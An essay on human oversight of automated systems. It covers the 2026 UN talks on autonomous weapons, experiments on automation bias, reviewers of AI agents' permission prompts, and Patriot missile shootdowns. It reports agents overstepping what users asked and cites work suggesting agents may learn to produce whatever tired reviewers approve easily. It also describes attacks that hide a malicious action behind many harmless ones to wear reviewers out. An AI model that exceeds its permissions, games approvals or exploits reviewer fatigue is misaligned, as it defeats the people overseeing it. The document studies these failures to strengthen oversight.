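Governments reopened the question when they met for the final week, from 31 August to 4 September 2026. The chair had proposed new wording that would let people exercise control directly or indirectly, provided they determined from the attack's anticipated effects that using the weapon would comply with the law of war.

According to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), Israel and Norway both disliked this condition, for opposite reasons. Israel's delegate feared that it might require a human determination in each specific use. He wanted human judgment to include choices about design, mission planning and operating limits, without continuous supervision. Norway's delegate feared that a determination before activation would always be enough under it. The delegate accepted that this is sometimes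 enough, but cited the duty of constant care in Article 57, which requires people to reassess an attack when circumstances change.

Pakistan's delegate noticed another problem. A commander could meet the condition by deciding in good faith that the weapon would comply with the law, even if she couldn't restrain it afterwards. He distinguished care, which is a standard of conduct, from capacity, which is an ability to act. The commander who watches the road carefully before she launches the weapon has taken care, but she lacks capacity if she can't call it back in the fifth hour.

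Ireland and Norway wanted to require that capacity. One version of their wording required that people be able to give effect to their judgments throughout the weapon's operation. Singapore's delegate objected that in air defence, threats arrive within seconds, which hardly leaves a person time to intervene meaningfully. Norway answered that people must be able to apply the result of a judgment at the point when the law requires one, and that it was not asking for constant control.

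Singapore is right about a single interception, which nobody can reconsider halfway through. But a battery may stay in automatic mode all night, and between interceptions its operator can learn that an airliner has changed course and switch that mode off. Norway's requirement is reasonable if "operation" means the whole night, but impossible to meet if it means the ten seconds of an interception. So this disagreement, too, is partly about how to divide up the weapon's activity.

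The delegates also argued about whether control has to be human. Britain supported putting "control" before "human judgment" because it thought human mechanisms were only part of the control that compliance might require. Pakistan replied that people take every control measure, since only they limit the area, set the target profile or keep the ability to deactivate the weapon. Both points can be true of the weapon above the road, because software may stop it after an hour, but a person set that limit.

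The chair's wording also left the number of engagements out of the list of limits. Nigeria, Norway and the Red Cross were among those who asked him to restore it. Norway's delegate called it a very practical safeguard to limit the number of engagements before the weapon needs some kind of reauthorisation. A cap alone reduces harm by reducing the number of strikes. Requiring reauthorisation is stronger because it can also bring in a new judgment based on newer facts, but it adds little if the commander reauthorises the weapon without looking at the road again.

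### What the experts adopted

The experts adopted their report in the early hours of 5 September, though the chair dates it to 4 September because he had proposed stopping the clock. He later summarised it for the committee preparing the November review conference, in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. His summary and accounts by campaigners and journalists show several changes since December.

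| Subject | December 2025 draft | Adopted text, according to these accounts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Main phrase | "Human judgement and control" | "Control and human judgment" |
| Law that the weapon's use must comply with | International law, in particular humanitarian law | International law applicable in armed conflict, according to the chair; only humanitarian law, according to Human Rights Watch |
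| What people must judge | The legal obligations, especially in view of the effects of the weapon's functions | What measures are needed to comply with humanitarian law, according to OhmyNews |
| Ethics | Due regard for ethical considerations | No reference to ethical considerations |
| Measures of control | Five, including a limit on the number of engagements | A list remains, but the accounts don't settle whether it includes the number of engagements |

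The paragraph number for the measures kept changing, which matters when comparing statements from that week. The measures were in paragraph 36 in the July draft, 38 in the chair's new wording, 37 on 3 September, and apparently 36 again by the last day.

Shortly before adoption that day, Türkiye's delegate said for the record that her country reads paragraph 36(d) as allowing a weapon to perform functions autonomously, including for self-protection and navigation, within mission parameters that a human has already authorised. She added that the references to control and human judgment create no legal standard beyond existing law. Türkiye is not a party to Additional Protocol I, and she said the text applies to each state only to the extent of its own obligations.

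On this reading, the commander's order at noon could authorise every strike before dark, as long as each one stayed within the parameters. But her state's existing legal duties would still apply, and Türkiye's statement does not determine how other states interpret the text. Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* reports that the text is non-binding.

The Indian news agency IANS, citing the *Washington Post*, reports that the American and Russian delegations removed a provision requiring humans to review military targets identified by AI before an attack. If that is right, the experts came close to requiring a human judgment on each decision, then dropped the requirement.

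The public record only weakly supports this. The December draft has no such provision. Its closest equivalent is the human assessment of legal obligations, which could happen once, before the weapon has found any target. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), a statement of 1 September, describes the July version similarly, as oversight that lets a human assess compliance with legal obligations and ethical considerations. Israel proposed deleting that part of the measure. On 3 September the chair presented a revised draft, and the transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) suggests that he split the measure in two to keep that part.

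Human Rights Watch's list of what the final text lost includes the reference to ethical considerations but not target review. The *Post*'s sources may have meant the sentence on legal assessment, or a clause proposed late in the closed sessions. Losing the legal assessment would matter, because it was the draft's clearest demand for a human judgment about law. But a requirement to assess legality is not a requirement to review every target, and the removal of any such review requirement remains unconfirmed.

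Human Rights Watch lists another deletion that may matter more for a commander who approves many strikes at once. The July draft required the weapons to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable, and the final text mentions none of these qualities. A person who checks each truck can catch some of an unreliable weapon's mistakes, but a commander who approves a category of trucks depends on the weapon's reliability. In the example above, she has to know that the error rate is closer to 3% than to one in eight. The experts kept this form of control but dropped wording that would have pressed states to find out how the weapon behaves.

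### Where the Red Cross and Human Rights Watch stand

Both organisations support operating limits. They more or less accept that one judgment can cover many strikes when the targets are some objects, but not when the targets are people.

The International Committee of the Red Cross told the experts in September that the law does not necessarily require direct human control over a weapon itself. In its view, people must control the weapon's effects "in the circumstances of a specific attack", so it does not ask for a person to approve every target. But it does want states to prohibit the weapons that are hardest to control and to treat the limits on the rest as requirements.

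The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes two additions to the July draft. One would ban autonomous weapons that target people, including any weapon triggered by a person's presence, proximity or contact. The ICRC finds it difficult to imagine realistic combat in which such weapons would not pose a significant risk of unlawful attacks on civilians or on wounded, sick or surrendering soldiers.

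The other addition would restrict autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships, missiles and military radars. The ICRC contrasts these with a civilian bus that is a lawful target only while the army uses it to carry soldiers, and that returns to civilian use before the weapon strikes. The restriction would therefore limit autonomous weapons to the targets for which an early judgment is most likely to stay correct.

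It would reduce the error rate above the road, but not to zero. An army truck is military by nature, but a sensor may not be able to tell it from the farmer's army-surplus truck.

Human Rights Watch took a similar position on the July draft. It supported limits on scale, type of target, time, space and number of engagements. It wanted to keep the assurance that only a human could change the weapon's target and mission parameters, and to keep the ability to deactivate or neutralise the weapon. It asked the experts to add "human" to both "judgment" and "control". It also wanted a ban on autonomous weapons that target people.

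Human Rights Watch said the ban could wait for treaty negotiations, whereas the ICRC recommended adding its ban and restriction to the experts' draft straight away. Both thought the draft was already good enough to start negotiations. In November, *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), which Human Rights Watch issued with Amnesty International and the campaign Stop Killer Robots, called for a protocol to prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate others.

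For attacks on people, their position is close to Asaro's. If states banned autonomous weapons that target people, a human would have to select each person attacked with any remaining weapon. For attacks on tanks or radars, they accept that a commander can judge several strikes in advance, as long as the limits are real. Russia also supports human control, but it told the preparatory committee that each state should choose the forms and methods of that control. A state could then decide that a general order for a long mission was enough human control.

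### Two more years

At the review conference in November, some delegations objected to a mandate to "negotiate" an instrument, so governments agreed to "develop" one, according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The conference's president said the work would clarify which weapons the law of war can prohibit and which it can only regulate. The experts will also recommend whether the result should become a binding protocol, Anews reports. The ICRC regretted that the conference had not agreed to negotiate a binding instrument immediately.

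The new mandate leaves numerical limits open. The ICRC had pointed out in September that the proposed measures set no precise limit on a weapon's area or time in operation, since the details would vary from case to case. That flexibility is reasonable, because an hour over an empty sea is very different from an hour over a market town. But governments could accept all the proposed limits and still disagree about whether six hours above a road counts as one attack.

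## Can people judge every action at high volume?

If a judgment about a whole category of actions isn't enough, somebody has to judge each action, and critics doubt that people can keep doing this at high volume. A loan officer may read her first file of the week carefully and be signing refusals unread by Friday. She might have too little time, trust the program too much, or sign out of habit. Hiring more officers would give each one more time, but it wouldn't necessarily correct the excessive trust or the habit.

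### Staffing and deadlines

Suppose the bank's program proposes 1,000 decisions a day, and an officer needs fifteen minutes to read a file and decide. That is 250 hours of work a day, which would take 25 officers working ten hours each, or 36 working seven. If the bank employs only five officers, each working ten hours, they have three minutes per file. Poor decisions at that pace would show that the bank had hired too few officers, not that people can't judge 1,000 files a day.

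Whether the cost is reasonable depends on what is at stake. If an officer costs the bank $40 an hour, a 15-minute review costs $10, which is negligible for a mortgage but a fifth of the value of a $50 overdraft.

An AI agent's actions are harder to divide among reviewers, because the agent often can't choose its next step until it has seen the result of the last one. Twenty-five officers can read 25 loan files at once. But if a task has forty consequential steps in a row and each review takes fifteen minutes, the agent spends ten hours waiting, however many reviewers there are. A user who is willing to wait can still have every step reviewed.

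The air-defence battery can't wait. An operator who needs thirteen seconds to check a track and stop a launch can't do it in ten. Extra operators help when several missiles arrive together, since each can watch one track, but they don't give anyone more time to check it. More staff or a slower pace can therefore make it possible to review every action at high volume, but extra staff can't help when the deadline is shorter than the time one review takes.

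### Automation bias in experiments

Even reviewers who have enough time may follow the machine when it is wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning, takes its clearest estimate of automation bias from an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale, with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The experimenters had made the suggestions up. The first ten were all correct, to make the product look credible, and twelve of the next forty were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* gives these results:

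| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The radiologists read only 50 images, so it doesn't take thousands of cases for people to start following bad advice. But the table overstates the harm because it compares bad advice with good advice rather than with no advice, and good advice probably raised some of the scores in the middle column.

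*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, describes a simulated diagnostic study of 223 healthcare professionals. Correct AI support made an accurate decision about ten times as likely, while incorrect support pushed accuracy below what participants managed without help. The review also reports that people defer more when an answer is harder to check independently, which is a problem for a battery operator whose only information is the computer's own symbol.

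More recent experiments mostly find smaller effects, and some find that experts resist wrong AI output. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined 20 brain scans with and without AI. When the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 7 of 30 readings, compared with 19 of 30 without the AI. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings with or without it. With only nine readers, the result for the experts could easily be due to chance. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a 2025 experiment on reading X-rays, found that wrong feedback lowered accuracy by 4.8% overall and by 9.6% among students. Correct feedback raised overall accuracy by 13.4%.

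In another experiment, *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, trainee doctors categorised some cases correctly despite a wrong AI estimate, but in 19.4% of those cases they still changed the patient's management to fit the estimate. A loan officer might likewise notice that an applicant's salary has recovered and still confirm the refusal. Checking only whether reviewers understand the file would miss this.

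There is also evidence that reviewers can catch a machine's mistakes. Breast screening often uses two readers in turn. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, the odds that a mistaken first reading would end in a correct final decision were about twice as high when the first reader was an AI rather than a human. The second readers seem to have been more willing to overrule a machine than a colleague. Pairing an AI with a human was still less accurate overall than using two humans (80.8% against 85.0%), because the AI raised more false alarms. In *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, a randomised trial, cardiologists who oversaw a language model identified most of the things it had made up.

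Radiologists looking for fractures in children with brittle bones were also usually right when most of them disagreed with the AI. *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children* reports 86 instances in which at least five radiologists disagreed with the AI, and they were right in 76. These figures cover only cases in which most of the radiologists disagreed with the AI, so they can't show how often the radiologists accepted its mistakes.

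All of these reviewers were looking at medical images or records. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested automation bias in a national security setting in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024). They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with advice from a human or an AI. People with the least experience of AI tended to distrust it slightly. Those who knew a little were the most prone to automation bias, which levelled off among people who knew the most. If that holds for soldiers, a short introductory course might make operators trust AI more without making them better at spotting its errors. But the participants were members of the public, and officers who identify aircraft for a living may behave differently.

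None of these experiments tested what happens to reviewers over months of real work, but they do show that having time to decide doesn't by itself guarantee an independent judgment. In most of them, people saw the machine's answer before choosing their own, as a loan officer does when she confirms a refusal the program proposed.

### Green's criticism of oversight rules

Ben Green, who studies algorithms and public policy, argued in 2022 that rules requiring human oversight of government algorithms can do harm. He wrote that these rules rest on "an uninterrogated assumption" that people can oversee algorithms effectively. If people can't, the rules let agencies adopt flawed algorithms and escape responsibility for the damage. In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) quote Green to support their complaint that companies use the phrase "human in the loop" to make products look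 safe, much as polluters use environmental advertising.

Suppose a regulator discovers that a bank's program rejects applications from women who have just returned from parental leave. The bank answers that an officer confirms every rejection. She confirms 300 a day and almost never disagrees, but the answer sounds reassuring, so the bank keeps the program. Without her, the regulator might have asked whether the program was good enough to use. The bank can also blame her when an applicant complains.

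An officer who does nothing can even leave applicants with fewer rights. Wilson and colleagues point out that some protections in the EU's data protection law apply only to decisions based "solely on automated processing". If an institution adds a person to the process, applicants may lose those protections, and they may learn very little about what that person does.

Green's criticism is strongest against rules that require only a person's involvement. Asaro and Sharkey also want the reviewer to have information, time and authority. But a regulator can check that a signature exists much more easily than that somebody thought before signing. Green proposed that agencies should have to produce evidence that the oversight works before they adopt an algorithm. Someone who demands human judgment on each decision ought to welcome that test, although many existing arrangements would probably fail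 it.

Wilson and colleagues also cite a meta-analysis by Vaccaro and others of more than a hundred experiments, in which people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. The combination lost accuracy where the AI was better than the people, and gained where it wasn't. So if the bank's program becomes more accurate than its officers, having them review its decisions could make those decisions worse. But because the comparison is with the better of the two, a combination that does worse can still be more accurate than an officer working alone.

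### How people approve and interrupt AI agents

AI agents provide the most direct evidence about volume, because they can ask for approval hundreds of times a day. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask users before running most commands. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of these prompts. In August 2026, Anthropic put the figure at 97% and announced that an automated check would replace the prompts by default for most individual and small-team customers. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reported that a quarter of interactive sessions were already starting with permission checks turned off.

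Anthropic also tested how well people review permission prompts. It hired 1,053 testers to work in a practice environment and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected the command 143 times (13.6%). The automated check, which uses a language model, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The testers caught only six that the check had let through, so using both would have stopped 943.

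Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more prompts. This decline supports the claim that volume weakens review, although the testers who got through fifty prompts may have been faster and less careful to begin with. But volume was only part of the problem, and shorter sessions wouldn't have fixed the rest, since testers who had seen few prompts still missed about 83% of the dangerous commands.

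People may do better than this in their own work, since the testers had no code of their own to lose. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, since it reports that business customers who adopted the automated check merged about 25% more code changes. In an earlier test on 52 real cases where the agent had overstepped, the check missed 17%. Anthropic still advises users to personally review high-stakes changes to production systems.

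Ordinary users did better in a smaller experiment. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), people without a software background supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. The 34 participants who decided on each action separately blocked 59.6% of those seven and allowed 94.1% of the actions the task required. They spent an average of 142 seconds on the prompts, about eight seconds each.

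These participants saw a plain description of what the action would do, including the amount, the data or the recipient, while Anthropic's testers saw commands. That may explain part of the difference, but so may the number of prompts, the people and the kind of mistake. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of "python3 setup.py", a command that looks routine but runs whatever code is in the file. Few people could judge it from the prompt. The paper examined 290 reports of problems, and user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, users had approved everything automatically, and in 31 the prompt gave them too little information, with some overlap.

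*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) studied 400 people who reviewed code changes that AI agents had proposed to open-source projects. It covered 11,429 reviews over seven months. The reviewers approved 27.9% of the changes in the first tenth of their reviews and 42.4% in the last tenth, while their comments on the code fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. In the same projects, the approval rate for changes written by humans fell.

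Yu and colleagues think habit explains the rise in approvals better than growing confidence in good code does, because reviewers who began approving more also tended to comment less. But they had no measure of the code's quality, and better code would also need fewer comments. The code may have improved because reviewers learned to give the agents clearer instructions. Even at the end of the period, reviewers were approving fewer than half of the agents' changes.

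Some software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) reported growing less careful, clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review when they were short of time. That makes it risky for a company to treat past approvals as a sign of what a user wants. But the idea that people look less closely as requests build up within a session is still listed as a hypothesis in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), an exploratory study of developers.

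People can also supervise agents without approving each action. New users of Claude Code let the agent run without manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and the share grows with experience, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. Experienced users also interrupt more often. A February 2026 Anthropic study, reproduced in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), found that new users interrupted the agent in 5% of turns and more experienced users in about 9%. These figures suggest that people move from approving each step to watching and stepping in, though Anthropic cautions that some users may just be changing a default setting they never liked. The figures don't show whether the interruptions come in time or prevent the serious mistakes.

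### What an approval rate can show

Anthropic takes an approval rate of 97% as a sign that many users click by reflex. Careful users might also approve most commands, though, because most are probably safe, as Anthropic accepts.

Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests and five are dangerous. A perfect reviewer rejects those five and approves the other 995, or 99.5%. Another reviewer, who reads nothing and rejects 3% at random, has only a 3% chance of stopping any particular dangerous request. But his approval rate is about 97%, so he looks stricter than the perfect reviewer.

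To tell the two apart, somebody has to know which requests were bad. Anthropic's planted commands are therefore much better evidence than its approval rate. Yan's experiment has the same advantage, because he decided beforehand which actions went too far. Even so, approving one of those actions wasn't always careless. Thirty of the 34 participants let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight without being asked, but only seven let it announce publicly that the user was travelling. Those who allowed the call may have read the request and liked the idea.

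Claude Code users reject 39% of the agent's plans, compared with 3% of its requests for permission, so they don't approve everything. But a user may reject a plan because they prefer a different method, not because they have found a danger in it.

Review time can also be a misleading measure of care. In Yu and colleagues' data, the median time from proposing a change to reviewing it rose from 3.9 hours to 13.5, but this includes time waiting in a queue, and reviewers were writing fewer comments.

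### Slow the system or improve the review

People who demand a human judgment on each decision can accept nearly all of this evidence and conclude that if reviewers can't keep up, the system is proposing actions too fast. A stream of permission prompts is close to the rushed confirmation that Asaro and Sharkey already reject, so its failure doesn't count against the careful review they want.

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulates a reviewer who tires as an agent's requests pile up. If she stays fresh for 25 reviews, sending her all 125 actions lets 57% of the dangerous ones through, while sending her only 64% of the actions lets 42% through. Less review is safer in this model, but that result depends on having a single reviewer. The model assumes that a fresh reviewer never makes a mistake, so five reviewers with 25 actions each would stop every dangerous one. The simulation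 therefore also supports having people judge every action, if there are enough reviewers. Real people err even when fresh, as Turan acknowledges, and he assumed the rate at which they tire without measuring it. His model is still a good argument against sending every action to one person.

Attackers are another reason to limit each reviewer's load. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes work at Google DeepMind that anticipates attacks designed to wear reviewers out. In Turan's simulation, an attacker who hid one malicious action behind fifty harmless ones got it approved 40% of the time when the system sent most routine actions to the reviewer.

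Slowing the system can harm the people who depend on it as well as the company that built it. If careful review turns a one-day loan decision into a six-week one, some applicants will lose the house they wanted to buy. At the air-defence battery, a delay can let the missile land. Defenders of per-decision judgment can accept the delay at the bank for the sake of a fair decision, but for the battery they need either an exemption, which Asaro was willing to discuss, or an argument for going without automatic fire.

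Their reply also assumes that better review is possible. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) are less confident. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, they argue that using AI agents weakens the skills needed to supervise them. They add that companies make this worse when they train agents on tired users' approvals, since the agents may learn to produce whatever is easiest to approve without careful checking. The position paper contains no new data, but it collects many possible remedies, with widely varying evidence behind them.

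Explaining the machine's answer is one of the most popular ideas for reducing automation bias, but *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that explanations don't consistently reduce it and can increase trust in wrong advice. Mitchell and colleagues add that people rarely study explanations closely and that the explanations can themselves be wrong.

A more promising remedy is to have reviewers, such as the loan officer, read the file and write down a decision before they see the program's score. This would keep the score from shaping her first impression and create a record of her disagreements with it. She could still defer to the program afterwards, as the trainee doctors did. The remedy also saves no time, because she has to do the whole job herself. Mitchell and colleagues note early evidence that users may dislike systems that reduce overreliance, so a company that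 competes on convenience has little reason to offer them.

Experienced reviewers did better in the radiology experiments, but in Dratsch's they still misread more than half of the wrongly labelled mammograms. An organisation that relies on experts also has to keep producing them. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that people regularly do the work without AI. That is sensible if practice made the experts good, but nobody has shown that it maintains the skills of people who supervise AI agents.

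Another approach is to have people review many actions at once. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes agents that ask for approval of a whole plan, or of a finished set of code changes. Users reject plans more often, which suggests that they pay more attention to them. But a user who approves a plan has made one judgment about many actions, and the agent may depart from the plan when something unexpected happens. Reviewing finished changes avoids that problem when the changes are easy to undo, but it comes too late for actions that can't be undone, such as sending an email.

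Rotating reviewers and giving them breaks should help if tiredness is the cause. Yu and colleagues recommend rotation, and the decline that Anthropic saw within sessions also supports it. Neither group tested whether rotation improves the results, and Anthropic's testers missed most of the dangerous commands even when they were fresh.

Organisations could at least measure how well their reviewers catch errors. If one proposed decision in a thousand is seriously wrong, a loan officer who reads forty files a day will meet one about every 25 working days, so neither she nor her manager will easily notice if she stops catching them. Mitchell and colleagues suggest planting known errors. If the bank added one false refusal to her files each day, and withdrew it before any letter went out, after a hundred days it would know what share she catches, to within about ten percentage points. She might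 also read more carefully if she expected to find errors. Mitchell and colleagues warn that this is a form of workplace surveillance and that managers could misuse the scores. Reviewers might also learn to recognise the planted files and go on missing the real mistakes.

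## Can a supervisor who rarely intervenes still intervene?

A loan officer who reviews every refusal gets worn down by the workload, while a supervisor on standby may have too little to do. Almost everything the machine does is fine, so she may go months without intervening and then have to respond correctly within seconds. Anyone who relies on her readiness needs some reason to think she can still intervene well after so long.

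### A test of readiness

A supervisor has to finish intervening before the harm becomes unavoidable, and a fast average time does not guarantee that. Suppose that after noticing an odd track, the air-defence operator needs ten seconds to check it, decide, press the button and have the launcher respond. She notices nine odd tracks in ten after one second, but the tenth takes her 21 seconds. On average she notices after three seconds and finishes after 13, which is within a window of 15 seconds, but one time in ten she finishes after 31 seconds and is too late.

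She can also fail at a step altogether. If she notices 70% of faults in time, correctly understands 80% of those, and stops the machine in 95% of the cases she understands, her chance of preventing the harm is 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.95, or about 0.53. She fails nearly half the time, even though she usually succeeds at each step.

Multiplying the probabilities of each step shows which improvements would help most. A perfect stop button would raise her chance only to 56%, whereas an alarm that helped her notice 90% of faults would raise it to 68%. With a second, equally good operator, the chance that at least one of them succeeds would be 78% if their failures were independent, but two people looking at the same wrong symbol will probably make the same mistake.

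The calculation is valid only if each figure is the chance that a step succeeds given that the earlier steps succeeded. A trainer who points out a faulty track and times the operator's response hasn't tested whether the operator would notice the fault unprompted, and noticing may be the step most likely to fail.

### Bainbridge's ironies

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why a supervisor might become less able to intervene as the machine gets better. She wrote mainly about industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft cockpits. She described a designer who considers human operators unreliable and automates everything he can. The operator is left with the tasks the designer couldn't automate, including taking over when the automatic system fails. Operators therefore keep the hardest part of the job and lose the easy parts that gave them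 practice.

Bainbridge argued that an expert operator who only monitors a plant may become a beginner again, because physical skills decay without use. An experienced operator can move the plant to a new output level smoothly, with few adjustments, while a beginner makes the output swing back and forth around the target. When an operator who has only been monitoring takes over, something has probably gone wrong already, and she needs more skill than usual. She may be unable to tell whether the fault or her own clumsy correction is making the plant behave oddly.

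Operators also need to know what the plant is doing when they take over. Bainbridge observed that people who controlled plants by hand might arrive fifteen to thirty minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone who must take over from a computer in seconds has to act on very little information. A user can be in the same position when an AI agent has been working alone for two hours. Mitchell and colleagues apply Bainbridge's argument to AI agents. They describe research in which experienced developers assumed that an agent would follow its plan, and became distant from the code they had to review.

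Monitoring is difficult even for a practiced supervisor. If a company installs a computer because it decides faster and weighs more factors than a person can, the supervisor can't check in real time that it is following its rules. She can judge only whether its decisions look acceptable. The computer may also hide a developing fault by compensating for it until it no longer can, which leaves her less time to respond. Bainbridge therefore wanted automatic systems to fail obviously.

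She suggested that operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator. She also suggested alarms to draw attention to rare events, although somebody then has to notice when the alarm system fails. She thought that only a reliable automatic response could handle a failure that takes a few seconds and gives no warning, and that if engineers couldn't provide one, nobody should build a plant whose failure would have unacceptable consequences.

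Bainbridge based her argument on earlier studies and industrial experience, not a new experiment. She also did not claim that every supervisor loses their skills. Operators who deal with alarms throughout the day get plenty of practice. The last irony she describes is that the most successful automated systems, which seldom need human intervention, may require the greatest investment in training.

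### Attention and rare targets

Bainbridge cited experiments on vigilance by the psychologist Norman Mackworth. In his best-known test, people watched a clock hand that moved in regular steps and reported the occasional double step. They got worse at this over time. Bainbridge concluded from such studies that after about half an hour, even a highly motivated person can't pay effective visual attention to a display where very little happens. She added that making the operator keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

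Shorter shifts might help with that decline, but people also miss rare things when they can look for as long as they like. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had people search hundreds of times for tools among overlapping, semi-transparent pictures, and varied how often a tool was present. *A review of eye tracking for understanding and improving diagnostic interpretation* gives the approximate detection rates.

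For *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal workload of 14 radiologists at a city hospital. They spread these over nine months to keep cancer at around 1% of cases. Nine months after that phase ended, six of the radiologists read all 100 mammograms in a laboratory, where half the cases had cancer.

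In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs studied even rarer items by analysing millions of searches from a baggage-screening game. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports how often players found the illegal items.

| People searching | Missed when targets were more common | Missed when targets were rare |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wolfe and colleagues' participants | About 7%, with a target in half the images | About 30%, with a target in 1% |
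| Evans and colleagues' radiologists | 12%, with cancer in half the cases | 30%, with cancer in about 1% |
| Mitroff and Biggs's players | 8%, for items that appeared more than 1% of the time | 73%, for items that appeared less than 0.15% of the time |

The radiologists' results are the most relevant to supervision, because the radiologists were trained people doing their own jobs and none reported recognising a planted case. They missed 15 of the 50 cancers in the clinic. All six laboratory readers found seven of those 15, so the images of those seven contained enough information to detect the cancer. But the laboratory differed from the clinic in other ways too, since the readers knew they were in an experiment and no patient's treatment depended on their answers. Evans and colleagues reply that these differences should have made readers less motivated in the laboratory, yet they did better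 there.

When targets are rare, searchers seem to become less willing to report an ambiguous one and quicker to stop looking. This is often sensible, because an operator who has seen thousands of correct identifications has good reason to expect the next one to be correct too. But that expectation also makes her likely to let the rare mistake through.

Whether people miss more targets when targets are rare depends on the task. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, found that people caught many of their mistakes when they could correct their last response, because they had often answered too quickly. If an AI agent held each email for thirty seconds before sending it, its user would have a similar second chance. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* found no increase in misses when targets were rare, even among novices, perhaps because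 the task was fairly easy.

Other remedies have done less well. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven that Wolfe and others tried, including slower responses and a second searcher. Only bursts of frequent targets, with feedback on each answer, helped people find rare ones, but they also produced more false alarms. False alarms are a bigger problem at the battery than at the bank, where an officer can reread the file.

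These experiments mostly used images that stayed on the screen until the person moved on. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* notes that the signals in vigilance experiments disappear. The battery's operator has limited time to find a rare bad track, so she may do worse than the radiologists.

### The Patriot shootdowns

Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, counts 11 engagements by the US Army's Patriot batteries during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, of which nine succeeded against ballistic missiles. The other two, or 18%, destroyed the British Tornado and the American F/A-18. That percentage leaves out any friendly aircraft that crews correctly spared, so it is not the supervisors' failure rate.

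The Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait and had just started to descend. Its flight path met the Patriot computer's broad criteria for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the Patriot crew's radar showed such a missile coming directly at them. They checked for a friendly identification signal, got no response and fired, killing both men in the Tornado.

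The crew had about a minute to decide, which may have been enough time, but they had little reason to doubt the symbol. The Tornado's identification system had a fault that its aircrew didn't know about. The battery had no codes loaded for another identification mode that all coalition aircraft used. Much of the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew couldn't see what was happening in the wider airspace. The Army had also trained them to react quickly, fire early and trust the system, but had not concentrated on false alarms. The British inquiry thought that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed.

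Under the test, the crew noticed the track and could act, but had very little chance of understanding it. Sharkey used the Patriot as evidence against giving a supervisor only a timed veto. The Tornado shootdown is weak evidence for his argument. By the ministry's account, the crew launched the missile themselves, so a rule requiring a person to approve each launch would not have saved the aircraft.

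The F/A-18 was lost after commanders had tried to make the system safer. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) recounts that they wanted a second look before any launch, so they kept the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby. Then radar interference produced a false missile track, and the battalion-level officer in charge ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant them to prepare, but because the batteries were in automatic mode, his order had the effect of an order to fire. He either didn't know which mode they were in or had forgotten.

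An Army board thought he had enough evidence after launch to stop the missile, and recommended reprimanding him for not doing so. Hawley, an Army psychologist who investigated the shootdowns, thought the board was judging him in hindsight. The general who had asked for the investigation described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

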